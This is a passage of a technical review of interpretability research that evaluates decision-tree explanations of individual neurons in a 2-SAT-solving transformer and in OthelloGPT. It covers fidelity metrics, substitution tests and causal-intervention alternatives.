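### Why some assignments lower the activation

Another reason Palumbo and colleagues tried trees is that some neurons activate less when certain assignments satisfy the formula. An OR can't express this, because one more satisfying assignment can change its prediction from "does not fire" to "fires" but never the reverse. A tree can express "fires if TTTTT satisfies the formula, unless FTTFT does too", because either answer to a test can lead to the "fires" label.

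A satisfiability checker can still work if some of its neurons turn off when a formula has an extra solution, as long as another neuron responds to that solution. The network has 34 neurons for 32 assignments, with a good deal of overlap between the neurons.

The weights allow this kind of behaviour. Since the first block gives each clause a nearly fixed representation, a neuron's activation depends on the formula almost entirely through how often each clause occurs. In a slightly simplified notation, Palumbo and colleagues derive this total for a neuron in the second block, before the ReLU:

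z = c + Σ_h (Σ_k d_hk u_hk n_k) / (Σ_k d_hk n_k)

Here n_k is the number of times clause k occurs in the formula, d_hk is the relative attention that head h gives to clause k, u_hk is the clause's effect on the neuron through that head, and c is a constant. Each head contributes a weighted average of the effects of the clauses present.

Suppose c is 1 and only one head matters, and it attends equally to all ten clauses. Clauses that TTTTT breaks push by −20, and all others push by 0. If TTTTT satisfies the formula, z is 1 and the neuron fires. A single broken clause lowers the average push to −2 and z to −1, so the ReLU outputs 0. The neuron therefore computes φ[TTTTT]. If c is −1 and broken clauses push by +20 instead, z is −1 when TTTTT satisfies the formula and at least 1 when it doesn't, so the neuron fires exactly when TTTTT fails.

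Palumbo and colleagues extend the construction to an OR of several parts, using one head per part. Each part requires one or more assignments to satisfy the formula. A head subtracts 1 if its part fails and nothing if it holds, and c equals the number of parts, so z reaches zero only if every part fails. With four heads, a neuron can handle up to four parts, while a four-leaf tree can express an OR of at most three assignments. The limit on leaves is therefore tighter than the architecture's limit, at least for rules of this type.

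The construction proves that one neuron can compute such rules, but not that the trained neurons compute them this way. It also relies on extreme weights that training may not produce. With a push of −4 instead of −20, one broken clause would leave z at 0.6, and the neuron would still fire even though TTTTT doesn't satisfy the formula. Two broken clauses would bring z to 0.2, below the cut-off. Whether that neuron fires would therefore depend on how many clauses TTTTT breaks, which none of the 32 descriptors records.

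### One neuron at three sizes

Palumbo and colleagues fitted a tree with at most four leaves to each evaluating neuron. They also show how the tree for one neuron, unit 29, changes with this limit.

| Leaf limit | Leaves | "Fires" leaves | "Does not fire" leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| None | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The two-leaf tree explains the neuron by whether one assignment satisfies the input. The four-leaf tree makes three tests, one of them φ[TTTTT], but has only one "fires" leaf, so its formula is a single AND of at most three conditions. Each condition says that some assignment does or doesn't satisfy the input. An OR of assignments can express the AND only if the AND reduces to one positive condition.

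Suppose the four-leaf tree begins with the same test as the two-leaf tree, as it would under best-first growth with majority labels. To recover firings that the smaller tree missed, it would need a second "fires" leaf, on the other side of that test. It has only one, so the two extra tests can remove false alarms but can't increase recall.

The unlimited tree is different in kind, because its four "fires" leaves give an OR of four ANDs. It tests φ[FTTFT] in two places, and this sort of repetition makes a tree longer than its formula. It also tests TTTTT, FFTFF, TFTFT, TFTFF and TFFFT. Of these six assignments, all but TTTTT set x3 to false. That could be a coincidence, since half of all assignments do. But if unit 29 responds to formulas that have a solution with x3 false, the tree can't express that briefly, because "some assignment with x3 false satisfies the formula" is an OR of 16 descriptors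 and would take 17 leaves. Adding that condition as a single descriptor and refitting the tree would be an easy way to test whether the unit responds to it.

### What happens to F1 as trees grow

Palumbo and colleagues plot the F1 of each neuron's tree against the neuron's largest effect on the SAT logit, with separate panels for trees of two leaves, four leaves and unlimited size. They mark the evaluating neurons separately from the rest. The plots show whether the trees predict the neurons that most affect the answer well, since a poor tree would matter much less for a neuron with almost no effect.

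They conclude that even very small trees are "reasonably strong predictors" of the neurons and that more complex trees are not significantly better. This suggests that limiting trees to four leaves reduces predictive fidelity only slightly. The limit also makes the explanations much easier to read, since the trees for all 34 neurons have at most 136 leaves in total. If every tree were as large as the unlimited one for unit 29, there would be 340.

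Large trees gain so little partly because their descriptors are rarely true. A given assignment satisfies a random formula only about 5.6% of the time, and two assignments that differ in two variables both satisfy it only 0.4% of the time. A leaf below two "yes" answers can therefore cover very few formulas. Even if it corrects every prediction for those formulas, it will hardly change the F1 of a neuron that fires on 10% or 20% of inputs.

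A substantial part of a neuron's rule can add only a little to F1. For example, another invented neuron fires when the formula has a solution with x0, x1 and x2 all true. Four assignments have all three true: TTTTT, TTTTF, TTTFT and TTTFF. The rule is an OR of these four, so its smallest tree has five leaves. On random formulas with ten clauses, a tree that adds the assignments one at a time, always choosing the most useful one next, would score as follows.

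| Leaves | Assignments covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four-leaf tree has an F1 of 0.90, but it misses a quarter of the assignments the neuron detects. Worse, the three assignments it does include look like an arbitrary list. Adding one more leaf raises F1 by 0.10 and includes the fourth assignment, which lets a reader see that x3 and x4 don't matter.

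If most evaluating neurons followed rules like this one, the scores in the panel for unlimited trees would be visibly higher than those in the panel for four leaves. The finding of no significant gain counts against that, but it describes the neurons as a group. If one of the 34 gained 0.3 from a larger tree and the others gained nothing, the average would rise by less than 0.01. Anyone relying on the four-leaf tree for a particular neuron should compare that neuron's own scores at several tree sizes.

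A flat curve also doesn't show that the four-leaf trees are nearly complete, because all the trees use the same 32 descriptors and miss whatever those leave out. The descriptors record which assignments satisfy a formula, but not how many clauses the other assignments break or how often a clause is repeated. By the equation above, both can change a neuron's activation. For a neuron that depends on them, F1 would level off below 1, as it did for the first invented neuron after four leaves.

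F1 also gives every missed firing the same weight, although some affect the network's output more than others. A formula with many solutions probably activates several evaluating neurons, so the network would still output SAT if one of them didn't fire. For a formula with a single solution, the output may depend on just one or two. If a tree's errors fall mostly on single-solution formulas, it could have a high F1 and still be a poor substitute for the neuron.

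## Putting the trees in place of the neurons in the 2-SAT solver

F1 measures how well a tree predicts a neuron. Palumbo and colleagues also tested whether the predictions could replace the neurons, by substituting them into the network and checking whether it still gave the same answers. They did this with the four-leaf trees and with the simpler OR readings, which they call disjunction-only. The network gave the same answers more often with the disjunction-only readings, even though the trees predicted the neurons better.

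### Translating between activations and symbols

The interpretation has three parts, each matching a part of the network. The first turns the tokens into a list of ten clauses, as the first block does. The second uses either the trees or the disjunctions to turn the clauses into 34 Booleans (true/false values), one for each evaluating neuron. The third outputs SAT if at least one of these Booleans is true.

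The network works with numbers and the interpretation with symbols, so comparing them requires two maps at each stage. The map α_i turns the network's activations after part i into symbols, and γ_i turns symbols back into activations. For the first block, α_1 finds the clause whose standard representation is closest to the activations, while γ_1 puts that representation back and fills every other position with the average for that position.

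For each evaluating neuron, α_2 produces a Boolean that is true if the activation exceeds 0.5. The function γ_2 converts each Boolean back to an activation, which is 2 if true and 0 if false. It also sets the other 478 neurons to 0 and fixes the attention layer's direct contribution at its average. After this substitution, the 34 Booleans are the only information about the formula that reaches the output.

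### The four conditions

Let s_i be the network's state after part i and r_i the interpretation's state at the same stage. The interpretation computes each state from its own previous one, r_i = h_i(r_{i−1}), where h_i is its i-th part. Let rest_i stand for the parts of the network that come after part i, and t(x) for the network's normal output on input x. Each condition, which Palumbo and colleagues call an axiom, must hold on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

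| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | α_i(s_i) = r_i | Run separately from the start, the network and the interpretation reach the same symbols |
| Component equivalence | α_i(s_i) = h_i(α_{i−1}(s_{i−1})) | One part of the interpretation, given the network's own previous state, produces the right symbols |
| Prefix replaceability | rest_i(γ_i(r_i)) = t(x) | The output stays the same when the interpretation replaces everything up to part i |
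| Component replaceability | rest_i(γ_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(s_{i−1})))) = t(x) | The output stays the same when the interpretation replaces only part i |

The equivalence axioms measure predictive fidelity, and the replaceability axioms measure substitution fidelity. The prefix versions also detect errors that one part passes on to the next. To show this, Palumbo and colleagues altered the first part of the interpretation so that it replaced each clause with a random one with 1% probability. With ten clauses, this corrupts about 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% of formulas. With the tree readings, the prefix equivalence error at the neurons rose from 18.2% to 21.2%, and the prefix replaceability error rose from 1.28% to 3.12%. The component errors at the neurons didn't change, because those tests start from the network's own clauses.

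If every component equivalence error is at most ε, the prefix equivalence error after i parts is at most iε. This bound soon becomes useless in a deep network. Palumbo and colleagues could derive a bound for replaceability only under strong extra assumptions.

### Better predictions, worse replacements

The analysis used 80,000 test formulas, half of them satisfiable. Each reported error rate is the upper end of a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is the highest true error rate that would produce so few mismatches 5% of the time. With no mismatches, this bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/80,000), or about 0.0037%. The larger rates reported below are only slightly above the observed share of mismatches. For example, a reported 1.28% means mismatches on about 1.21% of the test formulas, and 0.29% means about 0.26%.

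| Part of the interpretation | Prefix equivalence error | Component equivalence error | Prefix replaceability error | Component replaceability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 0.0037% | 0.0037% | 4.18% | 4.18% |
| Neurons, as trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Neurons, as disjunctions | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Final OR, after trees | 1.28% | 0.43% | 1.28% | 0.43% |
| Final OR, after disjunctions | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.43% |

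A formula counts as a mismatch if even one of the 34 Booleans is wrong, so the equivalence error can be as high as 18.2% even when each tree predicts well. If the trees made their errors independently and at the same rate e, then 1 − (1 − e)^34 = 0.182, so each tree would be wrong on about 0.6% of formulas. The same calculation gives 1.1% for the disjunctions.

The errors probably aren't independent, since the neurons respond to overlapping sets of formulas. If several trees tend to fail on the same formulas, the average error per tree is higher than 0.6%. The average can't be much lower than 0.6%, because it would be 0.182/34, or 0.54%, even if each mismatch involved exactly one wrong tree.

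These error rates are small partly because each neuron fires rarely. If a neuron fires on 5.6% of formulas, a reading that always predicted "does not fire" would be wrong on only 5.6% of them. For the same neuron, a reading that makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms has an F1 of 0.95 at an error rate of 0.6%, and 0.90 at 1.1%.

The clause row shows the opposite pattern from the neuron rows. The interpretation recovered every clause in the test set, yet putting the standard representations back changed the output on up to 4.18% of formulas. Palumbo and colleagues attribute this to variation in the colon's representation and to traces of earlier clauses in later ones, both of which γ_1 leaves out. The perfect equivalence also depends on treating (x0 OR x1) and (x1 OR x0) as equal. If the order of literals mattered, the equivalence error would be 84.9%.

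The baseline for this test is removing the MLP neurons, which would make every answer UNSAT and so change about half of the answers on this balanced test set. Both readings change far fewer, about 0.3% and 1.3%. With 80,000 formulas, the difference between them is much too large to be sampling error, so the reading that describes the neurons less accurately does preserve the network's output better.

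### Why the disjunctions win

On an unsatisfiable formula, all 32 descriptors are false, so no disjunction fires. On a satisfiable formula, at least one descriptor is true. If every assignment is on at least one neuron's list, at least one disjunction then fires, so the OR of the disjunctions is an exact 2-SAT solver, regardless of how the individual neurons behave.

The 34 disjunctions that Palumbo and colleagues list cover all 32 assignments, and the clause parser made no mistakes on the test set. The interpretation must therefore answer every test formula correctly, so it can disagree with the network only where the network is wrong. This is consistent with the network's error rate of 0.24% on its original test set, since the disjunctions disagree with it on about 0.26% of the analysis formulas. Palumbo and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it follows from their lists.

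The trees cover only 30 of the 32 possible assignments. TFTFF and TTTFT appear in the trees' formulas only after a NOT, so if either is the only solution to a 2-SAT problem, no tree fires. For example, the clauses (x0 OR x1) and (x0 OR NOT x1) force x0 to be true. Adding (NOT x0 OR NOT x1), (NOT x0 OR x2), (NOT x0 OR NOT x3) and (NOT x0 OR NOT x4) leaves TFTFF as the only solution. The problem is satisfiable, but the trees give UNSAT.

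Two satisfying assignments can also stop each other from firing a tree. The tree for unit 36 fires if TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF doesn't, and the tree for unit 150 fires in the reverse case. No other tree can fire because of either assignment. A formula with exactly these two solutions therefore fires neither tree, although a formula with only one of them would fire a tree.

Palumbo and colleagues say they used Z3, an automated logic solver, to check whether the readings evaluate every 2-SAT formula correctly, but they don't state the result. By the argument above, the disjunctions should pass and the trees should fail. The trees can reject satisfiable formulas but not accept unsatisfiable ones, because each "fires" path requires at least one assignment to satisfy the input.

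The two missing assignments could plausibly explain the whole gap. The trees do worse on about 1% of all formulas, which is 2% of the satisfiable ones. If single-solution formulas are spread evenly over the 32 assignments, 2/32 of them, or 6.25%, have TFTFF or TTTFT as their solution. These formulas would account for the gap if about a third of satisfiable formulas had a single solution. Palumbo and colleagues don't report that share. Cancelling trees would also cause misses.

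The trees probably lose these assignments because of their majority labels. TFTFF is on the disjunction lists of units 10, 416 and 492, but the trees for these units each reduce to a single assignment (TFFFF, TTTFF and TFTFT respectively) that differs from TFTFF in one variable. The same is true of TTTFT and the three neurons whose lists include it. Perhaps each neuron mainly detects its own assignment but responds to the neighbouring one weakly or only some of the time. If it fires on less than half of the formulas in a leaf, the tree labels that leaf "does not fire". That label is correct for most formulas in the leaf, but if all three trees use it, they miss a solution that the network detects.

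Because the disjunctions are exact, their low replaceability error is also weak evidence about individual neurons. If someone shuffled the 34 disjunctions, giving unit 10's list to unit 29, unit 29's to unit 36, and so on, the OR would be the same. Since every evaluating neuron has a large positive effect on the SAT logit, the substituted network should still give nearly the same answers, yet the description of almost every neuron would be wrong. Checking the equivalence axioms would reveal the shuffle, so it is worth reporting both kinds of error.

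### Why a firing neuron counts as 2

γ_2 sets firing neurons to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5, which Palumbo and colleagues call amplification. When they set firing neurons to 0.5 instead, substitution changed the output on up to 24.9% of formulas with the trees and 13.5% with the disjunctions.

This happens because a neuron at 0.5 may add only about 1.5 units to the SAT logit, while the attention layer can subtract up to 6. If attention subtracts 5, for example, four such neurons have to fire before the network outputs SAT. With amplification, one neuron adds at least 5.8 units, which is usually enough by itself.

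Nearly all of these extra errors must be on satisfiable formulas, since neither the trees nor the disjunctions fire on unsatisfiable ones. Half the formulas are satisfiable, so without amplification the trees change the answer on about half of those, and the disjunctions on about 27%. The disjunctions probably do better because they overlap more. If each assignment is equally likely to be the solution, a formula with a single solution fires 1.8 disjunctions on average but only 1.1 trees.

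The threshold therefore discards information that the network uses. Activations of 0.6 and 2.5 both become "true", but their effects on the SAT logit differ by at least 5.5 units, which is almost as much as attention ever subtracts. Amplification replaces both activations with a value large enough to make the output layer behave like an OR, so it doesn't recover the difference.

Even the correct Booleans don't determine the network's answer. When Palumbo and colleagues applied the final OR to the neurons' actual on/off states, the result disagreed with the network on up to 0.43% of formulas. A single neuron at 0.6 makes the OR true but may be too weak to make the network answer SAT. Five neurons at 0.45 all count as off, so the OR is false, but together they add at least 6.5 units, which is enough for the network to answer SAT.

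The disjunctions disagree with the network on only 0.29% of formulas, even though they often get the neurons' states wrong. Correcting all their predictions would make the substituted network slightly worse at reproducing the original answers. Wrongly predicting that a neuron fires on a satisfiable formula is harmless because the answer should be SAT anyway, while correctly predicting a weak firing on an unsatisfiable formula can change the answer from UNSAT to SAT.

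Palumbo and colleagues describe the value 2 as arbitrary, and any larger value should give the same answers. With amplification, the test shows whether an OR over the readings reproduces the network's answer, but not whether the neurons combine in the way the readings suggest. A stricter test could set each firing neuron to its average activation when it fires, which would at least keep the differences between neurons.

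### What the axioms cannot distinguish

Two parts that always produce the same output from the same input will pass or fail all four axioms together, even if they compute that output differently. A tree tests assignments one after another, while a neuron adds up the effects of clauses. If the tree and the neuron agreed on every formula, we couldn't use the axioms to tell that the neuron doesn't work like a tree.

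One reply is to divide the interpretation into smaller parts, so that more of its intermediate states have to match. Palumbo and colleagues also propose two stricter axioms that require translating the interpretation into a neural network. The stronger axiom requires this network to have the same structure and parameters as the original, and the weaker one requires only the same architecture. They leave both axioms for future work because these are hard to establish. The objection matters little to anyone who only wants to know when a neuron fires, since two rules that always agree answer that question equally well.

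### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing also test interpretations by intervening on the network, but they use activations from real inputs, so they don't need γ_2 or an invented value such as 2.

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (2025), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, presents the general theory, including the interchange intervention. In this intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input and inserts part of its internal state into a run on another input. They make the corresponding swap in the simpler model and check whether both outputs change in the same way. The share of swaps with matching effects measures how well the simpler model approximates the network, as Millière and Buckner explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

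In the 2-SAT network, one could take unit 29's activation on a formula where it fires and insert it into a run on an unsatisfiable formula where no evaluating neuron is active. The OR model predicts that the answer will change to SAT. If the inserted activation is 2.5, it probably will. If it is 0.6, the network will probably still answer UNSAT, which would be evidence against the OR model. Interchange interventions like this one would show how the size of the activation affects the answer, which amplification hides.

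Their weakness is that someone has to guess which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the model. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong correspondences can miss a causal structure that exists. It also discusses interchange intervention training, which trains a network to match a chosen structure. This avoids the guess, but the explanation then applies to a network trained to fit it, not to one that learned its own method. Geiger and colleagues also define swaps for variables spread over many neurons, so researchers needn't match each variable to one neuron. In the 2-SAT network, the small number of evaluating neurons makes the guess easier, although a solution such as TFTFF may depend on three of them jointly.

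Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposes testing an interpretation by replacing activations with others that are equivalent under the interpretation, then checking whether the network still behaves the same way. If a tree correctly describes everything that matters about a neuron, we should be able to replace the neuron's activation on one formula with its activation on any other formula for which the tree makes the same prediction, without changing the network's behavior.

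This test could reverse the ranking of trees and disjunctions. A disjunction may predict "fires" for many formulas on which the neuron is off. Scrubbing would then sometimes insert an activation of 0 where the network needed a large one. The disjunctions are exact as a solver, but that wouldn't make up for these errors. The trees predict firing more accurately, so they would produce fewer such swaps, though weak firings could still cause errors.

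A vague interpretation can pass causal scrubbing too easily. If the interpretation is only that a neuron's activation depends on the whole formula, almost no two activations count as equivalent, so scrubbing makes almost no swaps and the network's behaviour hardly changes. The usual reply is that a specific interpretation deserves more credit than a vague one with the same score. Limiting the number of leaves helps because it forces the interpretation to be specific. A four-leaf tree that predicts only whether the neuron fires divides all formulas into two groups, and scrubbing can swap activations freely within each group.

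## Trees for the neurons of OthelloGPT

In the 2-SAT solver, only 34 neurons have a significant effect on the answer, so a person can study each one. OthelloGPT has 16,384 MLP neurons, 2,048 in each of its eight layers. Singh and colleagues therefore used trees both to search for neurons that follow short rules and to describe them.

### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

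*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained OthelloGPT, a network with about 25 million parameters, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves so far, with no description of the rules or the board. Since the games are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible.

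*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This probability rises during the game but reaches only 7.1% by move 58.

The network needs some record of the board to find the legal moves. Researchers look for one with linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a fact, such as the colour of a disc, from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Li and colleagues' linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong more than 20% of the time. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that the network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and that the rules depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes are over 99% accurate from the end of layer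 4 onwards (the layers are numbered 0 to 7). Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, describe the board the same way. This is good evidence that the descriptors Singh and colleagues chose for their trees match facts that the network represents.

### A neuron for part of one column

Singh and colleagues build on 2024 work by Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager, the last two of whom are also on Singh's team. Lin and colleagues found that many single neurons follow local rules. Their best-known example is L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1). Letters give the row and numbers the column, so B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below A4. The neuron fires if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", because the next prediction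 is for the other player.

The rule in this example comes from the case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, which starts from one position where the network's representation of C4 changed from undecided after layer 0 to "theirs" after layer 1. L1N421 contributed more to this change than any other neuron, and it seemed to respond to the move on A4. In 13 of the 50 games examined, however, B4 or C4 did not belong to the player who had just moved on A4. The neuron stayed off in the six of these games where one of the two squares was empty, but it fired in the other seven, where both were occupied and at least one belonged to the opponent. So the rule needs two more conditions, that B4 and C4 are not empty. It doesn't need a third for D4, probably because D4 is one of the four starting squares and is never empty.

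A tree can express this rule with three tests and four leaves. Suppose each of the 50 games contains the move A4 once and the neuron fires on no other move. It then fires 44 times. A two-leaf tree that tests only whether A4 was the last move has a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94. Adding a test for whether B4 is empty removes five of the six false alarms and raises F1 to 0.99. The test for C4 removes the last one. The B4 and C4 tests add very little to F1 because the squares below A4 are usually occupied by the time someone plays A4.

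The rule describes the neuron correctly even though it is wrong about Othello. In the seven games where the neuron fired by mistake, the neuron shifted the record of at least one square in the wrong direction, and later layers corrected the error. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change to C4, and the move on A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains only 20–25% of the change. Two other neurons that respond to the same column supplied much of the rest.

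The case study suggests that the network works out the board by adding up many rules like this one, each only roughly right, rather than by applying a single general procedure for flipping discs all over the board. Lin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) also found that an early MLP layer works like an AND gate, combining the states of at least three squares in a line to recognise a flipped disc. They studied sparse features instead of neurons, so their result supports the idea of local rules but not the claim that each rule has its own neuron.

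### Binary trees and regression trees

Lin and colleagues also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect the lines of discs that make a particular move legal. To find such neurons automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a binary tree and a regression tree for each neuron, using the same 320 descriptors and 6,000 games and a maximum depth of four.

The binary trees predict whether a neuron is on, meaning that its activation is above a tenth of its maximum, and are scored by F1. Zero would be a less natural cut-off here than for ReLU neurons, because OthelloGPT uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output can be as low as about −0.17.

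In the regression trees, each leaf predicts the average activation of its training positions, and the algorithm chooses the tests that leave the least variation within the leaves. Their score is R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A tree that predicts perfectly has an R² of 1, and a single leaf that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. This baseline is the same for every neuron, whereas the baseline for F1 depends on how often the neuron fires.

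A neuron's binary tree can have a high F1 even when its regression tree has a much lower R². Suppose a neuron outputs 0 except when a certain rule holds, which happens in 5% of positions. When the rule holds, the neuron outputs either 1 or 5, equally often. Since its maximum is 5, both values count as on, so a binary tree that encodes the rule has an F1 of 1. A regression tree with the same tests predicts 3 whenever the rule holds. If no descriptor separates the 1s from the 5s, its R² is 0.68.

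Suppose another neuron outputs 5 whenever the rule holds, 0.6 in a further 10% of positions that follow no pattern, and 0 in the rest. A regression tree that uses the rule has an R² of 0.97, because its errors on the weak activations are small. But 0.6 is just above the cut-off of 0.5, so the neuron counts as on in 15% of positions. A binary tree with the same rule misses two thirds of those positions, so its F1 is only 0.5.

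Singh and colleagues' main result comes from the regression trees. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%, which they call roughly half) have a tree with an R² above 0.7. A tree can meet this threshold and still miss up to 30% of the variation, so some of the 913 neurons may do a good deal that their trees don't describe.

They suggest that the other 1,135 neurons probably take part in computations that are more distributed or don't follow rules. This may be true of many, but a low score could also mean that a neuron's rule needs more than four tests or a descriptor that isn't on the list. For example, no descriptor gives the move number, so a tree would have to test which squares are still empty to explain a neuron that tracked how far the game had progressed.

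Singh and colleagues also replaced the true board state with the network's representation of it, as read by probes, and the regression trees did about equally well. Errors in that representation are therefore unlikely to explain many of the low scores.

### Why 6,000 games were enough

The network takes up to 59 moves as input, so 6,000 games give about 350,000 positions. Requiring at least 50 positions per leaf is therefore a weak restriction, since a leaf can cover as few as one position in 7,000. For L1N421, positions where A4 was the last move and C4 alone was empty came up once in 50 games. At that rate, 6,000 games would contain about 120 of them, enough for a leaf of their own.

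Singh and colleagues chose 6,000 games after fitting binary trees of depth eight to 60, 600, 6,000, 12,000 and 30,000 games. They tested the trees on 500 other games and counted the neurons with an F1 above 0.7. The count had almost stopped rising at 6,000 games. A tree of depth eight can have 256 leaves, so 60 games would provide only about 14 positions per leaf. Shallower trees have fewer leaves, so 6,000 games should be more than enough for depth four. The test varied the amount of data but not the depth, so it doesn't show how much limiting the depth to four reduces accuracy.

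### Comparison with lasso and RIPPER

To test whether simpler methods would do as well, Singh and colleagues compared the regression trees with lasso and the binary trees with RIPPER. The trees scored higher in both comparisons.

Lasso predicts the activation from a weighted sum of the descriptors, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, so it can't require several facts to hold at once. Take a neuron that outputs 1 when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, and 0 otherwise. If every square were independently and equally often mine, theirs or empty, the best weighted sum would have an R² of 0.23, while a tree with three tests would have an R² of 1. Squares in real games are not independent, so the gap will be different, but the weighted sum would still increase when only one or two of the conditions hold.

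RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction) learns a list of rules, each an AND of conditions, and predicts "on" if any rule holds. This is an OR of ANDs, so RIPPER can express any formula a tree can, sometimes more briefly. Its lower F1 must therefore come from how it searches for and prunes rules, which Singh and colleagues don't investigate.

The highest-scoring neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. This makes sense because the network's record of the board is nearly complete by the end of layer 4. A neuron in layer 5 can get "D1 is theirs" directly from its input and combine it with two or three similar facts. Neurons in earlier layers help produce that record from the list of moves. Some, such as L1N421, still follow a rule that the descriptors can express, but others may respond to intermediate results that have no simple description in terms of the board.

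### Comparing trees with a neuron's weights

F1 and R² depend only on when a neuron is active. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the trees test the same facts that the neuron's input weights pick out.

A linear probe reads each fact from the network's internal numbers using a list of weights, called a direction. Each square has five directions ("mine", "theirs", "empty", "flipped" and "just played"), making 320 in all, one for each descriptor. Singh and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's input weights align with each direction. For each neuron, they compared the facts whose alignment was more than two standard deviations from the average with the most important descriptors in the neuron's tree.

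They used two measures of overlap. Containment is the share of the probe's list that also appears in the tree's list. The Jaccard index is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, if the probe picks out four facts and the tree uses three of them plus one other, containment is 3/4 and the Jaccard index is 3/5. Adding facts to the tree's list never lowers containment, but it lowers the Jaccard index if those facts aren't on the probe's list.

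The trees did better than lasso and RIPPER on both measures. This result is useful support for the trees because it comes from the weights, while the trees were fitted only to activations. A tree could predict a neuron well by testing facts that are only correlated with the real cause, and comparing the tree with the weights can reveal this.

The comparison ignores how the facts combine, so a tree with the right squares but the wrong logic would still score well. The probe's list may also contain more facts than the neuron's rule uses. If the alignments followed a bell curve, about 15 of the 320 would pass the cut-off by chance, and a correct tree for a line of three squares could then have a containment of only 0.2.

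The weights are a sensible reference only if the network represents the board in the directions that the probes find. Singh and colleagues tested this at the end of layer 5, where their probe was 99.4% accurate. They removed the probe's directions from the network's activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, so there seems to be no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read.

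### From a tree to a searchable rule

Consider a neuron that detects the diagonal line C0, D1, E2, which makes C0 a legal move. A path to one of its "on" leaves might read:

C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND NOT (E2 is theirs) AND NOT (E2 is empty)

Merging the last two conditions gives:

C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine

The simplified rule has three conditions, but the path used all four tests that the depth limit allows. A tree can therefore reach the limit before it captures a rule with four conditions, even though the rule would fit if the tree used the most direct test for each condition.

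Singh and colleagues' software turns every neuron's tree into a formula of this kind and lets people search the formulas. Someone enters a pattern, and the program returns the neurons whose formulas are true when the pattern holds. For the pattern "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", four invented neurons would give these results:

| Neuron's formula | Match? |
|---|---|
| C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine | Yes |
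| C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs | Yes |
| (C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine) OR (C0 is empty AND C1 is theirs AND C2 is mine) | Yes |
| C0 is empty AND C1 is theirs AND C2 is mine | No |

The second neuron matches even though it also fires in many positions where the diagonal doesn't make C0 legal. The third responds to a row as well as the diagonal. So a match means the neuron should fire when the pattern is present, but it may also fire when the pattern is absent.

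A tree that matches when a neuron fires doesn't show what the neuron does once it fires. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their trees predict that the disc on G2 has just flipped. Two of the top four add "G2 is theirs" to the network's record of the board, as expected. The output weights of the other two show that they do something else related to G2. All four have similar rules for when they fire, so only their outputs distinguish them. Singh and colleagues therefore also removed neurons and replaced them with trees, to test their effect on the predicted moves.

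### Rules that need more than four tests

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trees of depth four may describe a neuron poorly if it depends on a long AND, such as one with five conditions. In Othello such rules are common. A line that flips one disc involves three squares, and each further disc adds another condition. Counting every line that could make a move legal on one of the 60 playable squares gives:

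| Discs flipped | Conditions | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 304 |
| 2 | 4 | 228 |
| 3 | 5 | 180 |
| 4 | 6 | 132 |
| 5 | 7 | 80 |
| 6 | 8 | 36 |

A tree of depth four can test all the conditions for only 532 of the 960 lines (55%). Short lines probably occur more often than long ones in real games, so the limit should affect less than 45% of cases there. But a neuron often responds to more than one line. If it detects two lines of three squares that lead to the same empty square, it depends on five conditions, and no tree of depth four can represent its rule exactly.

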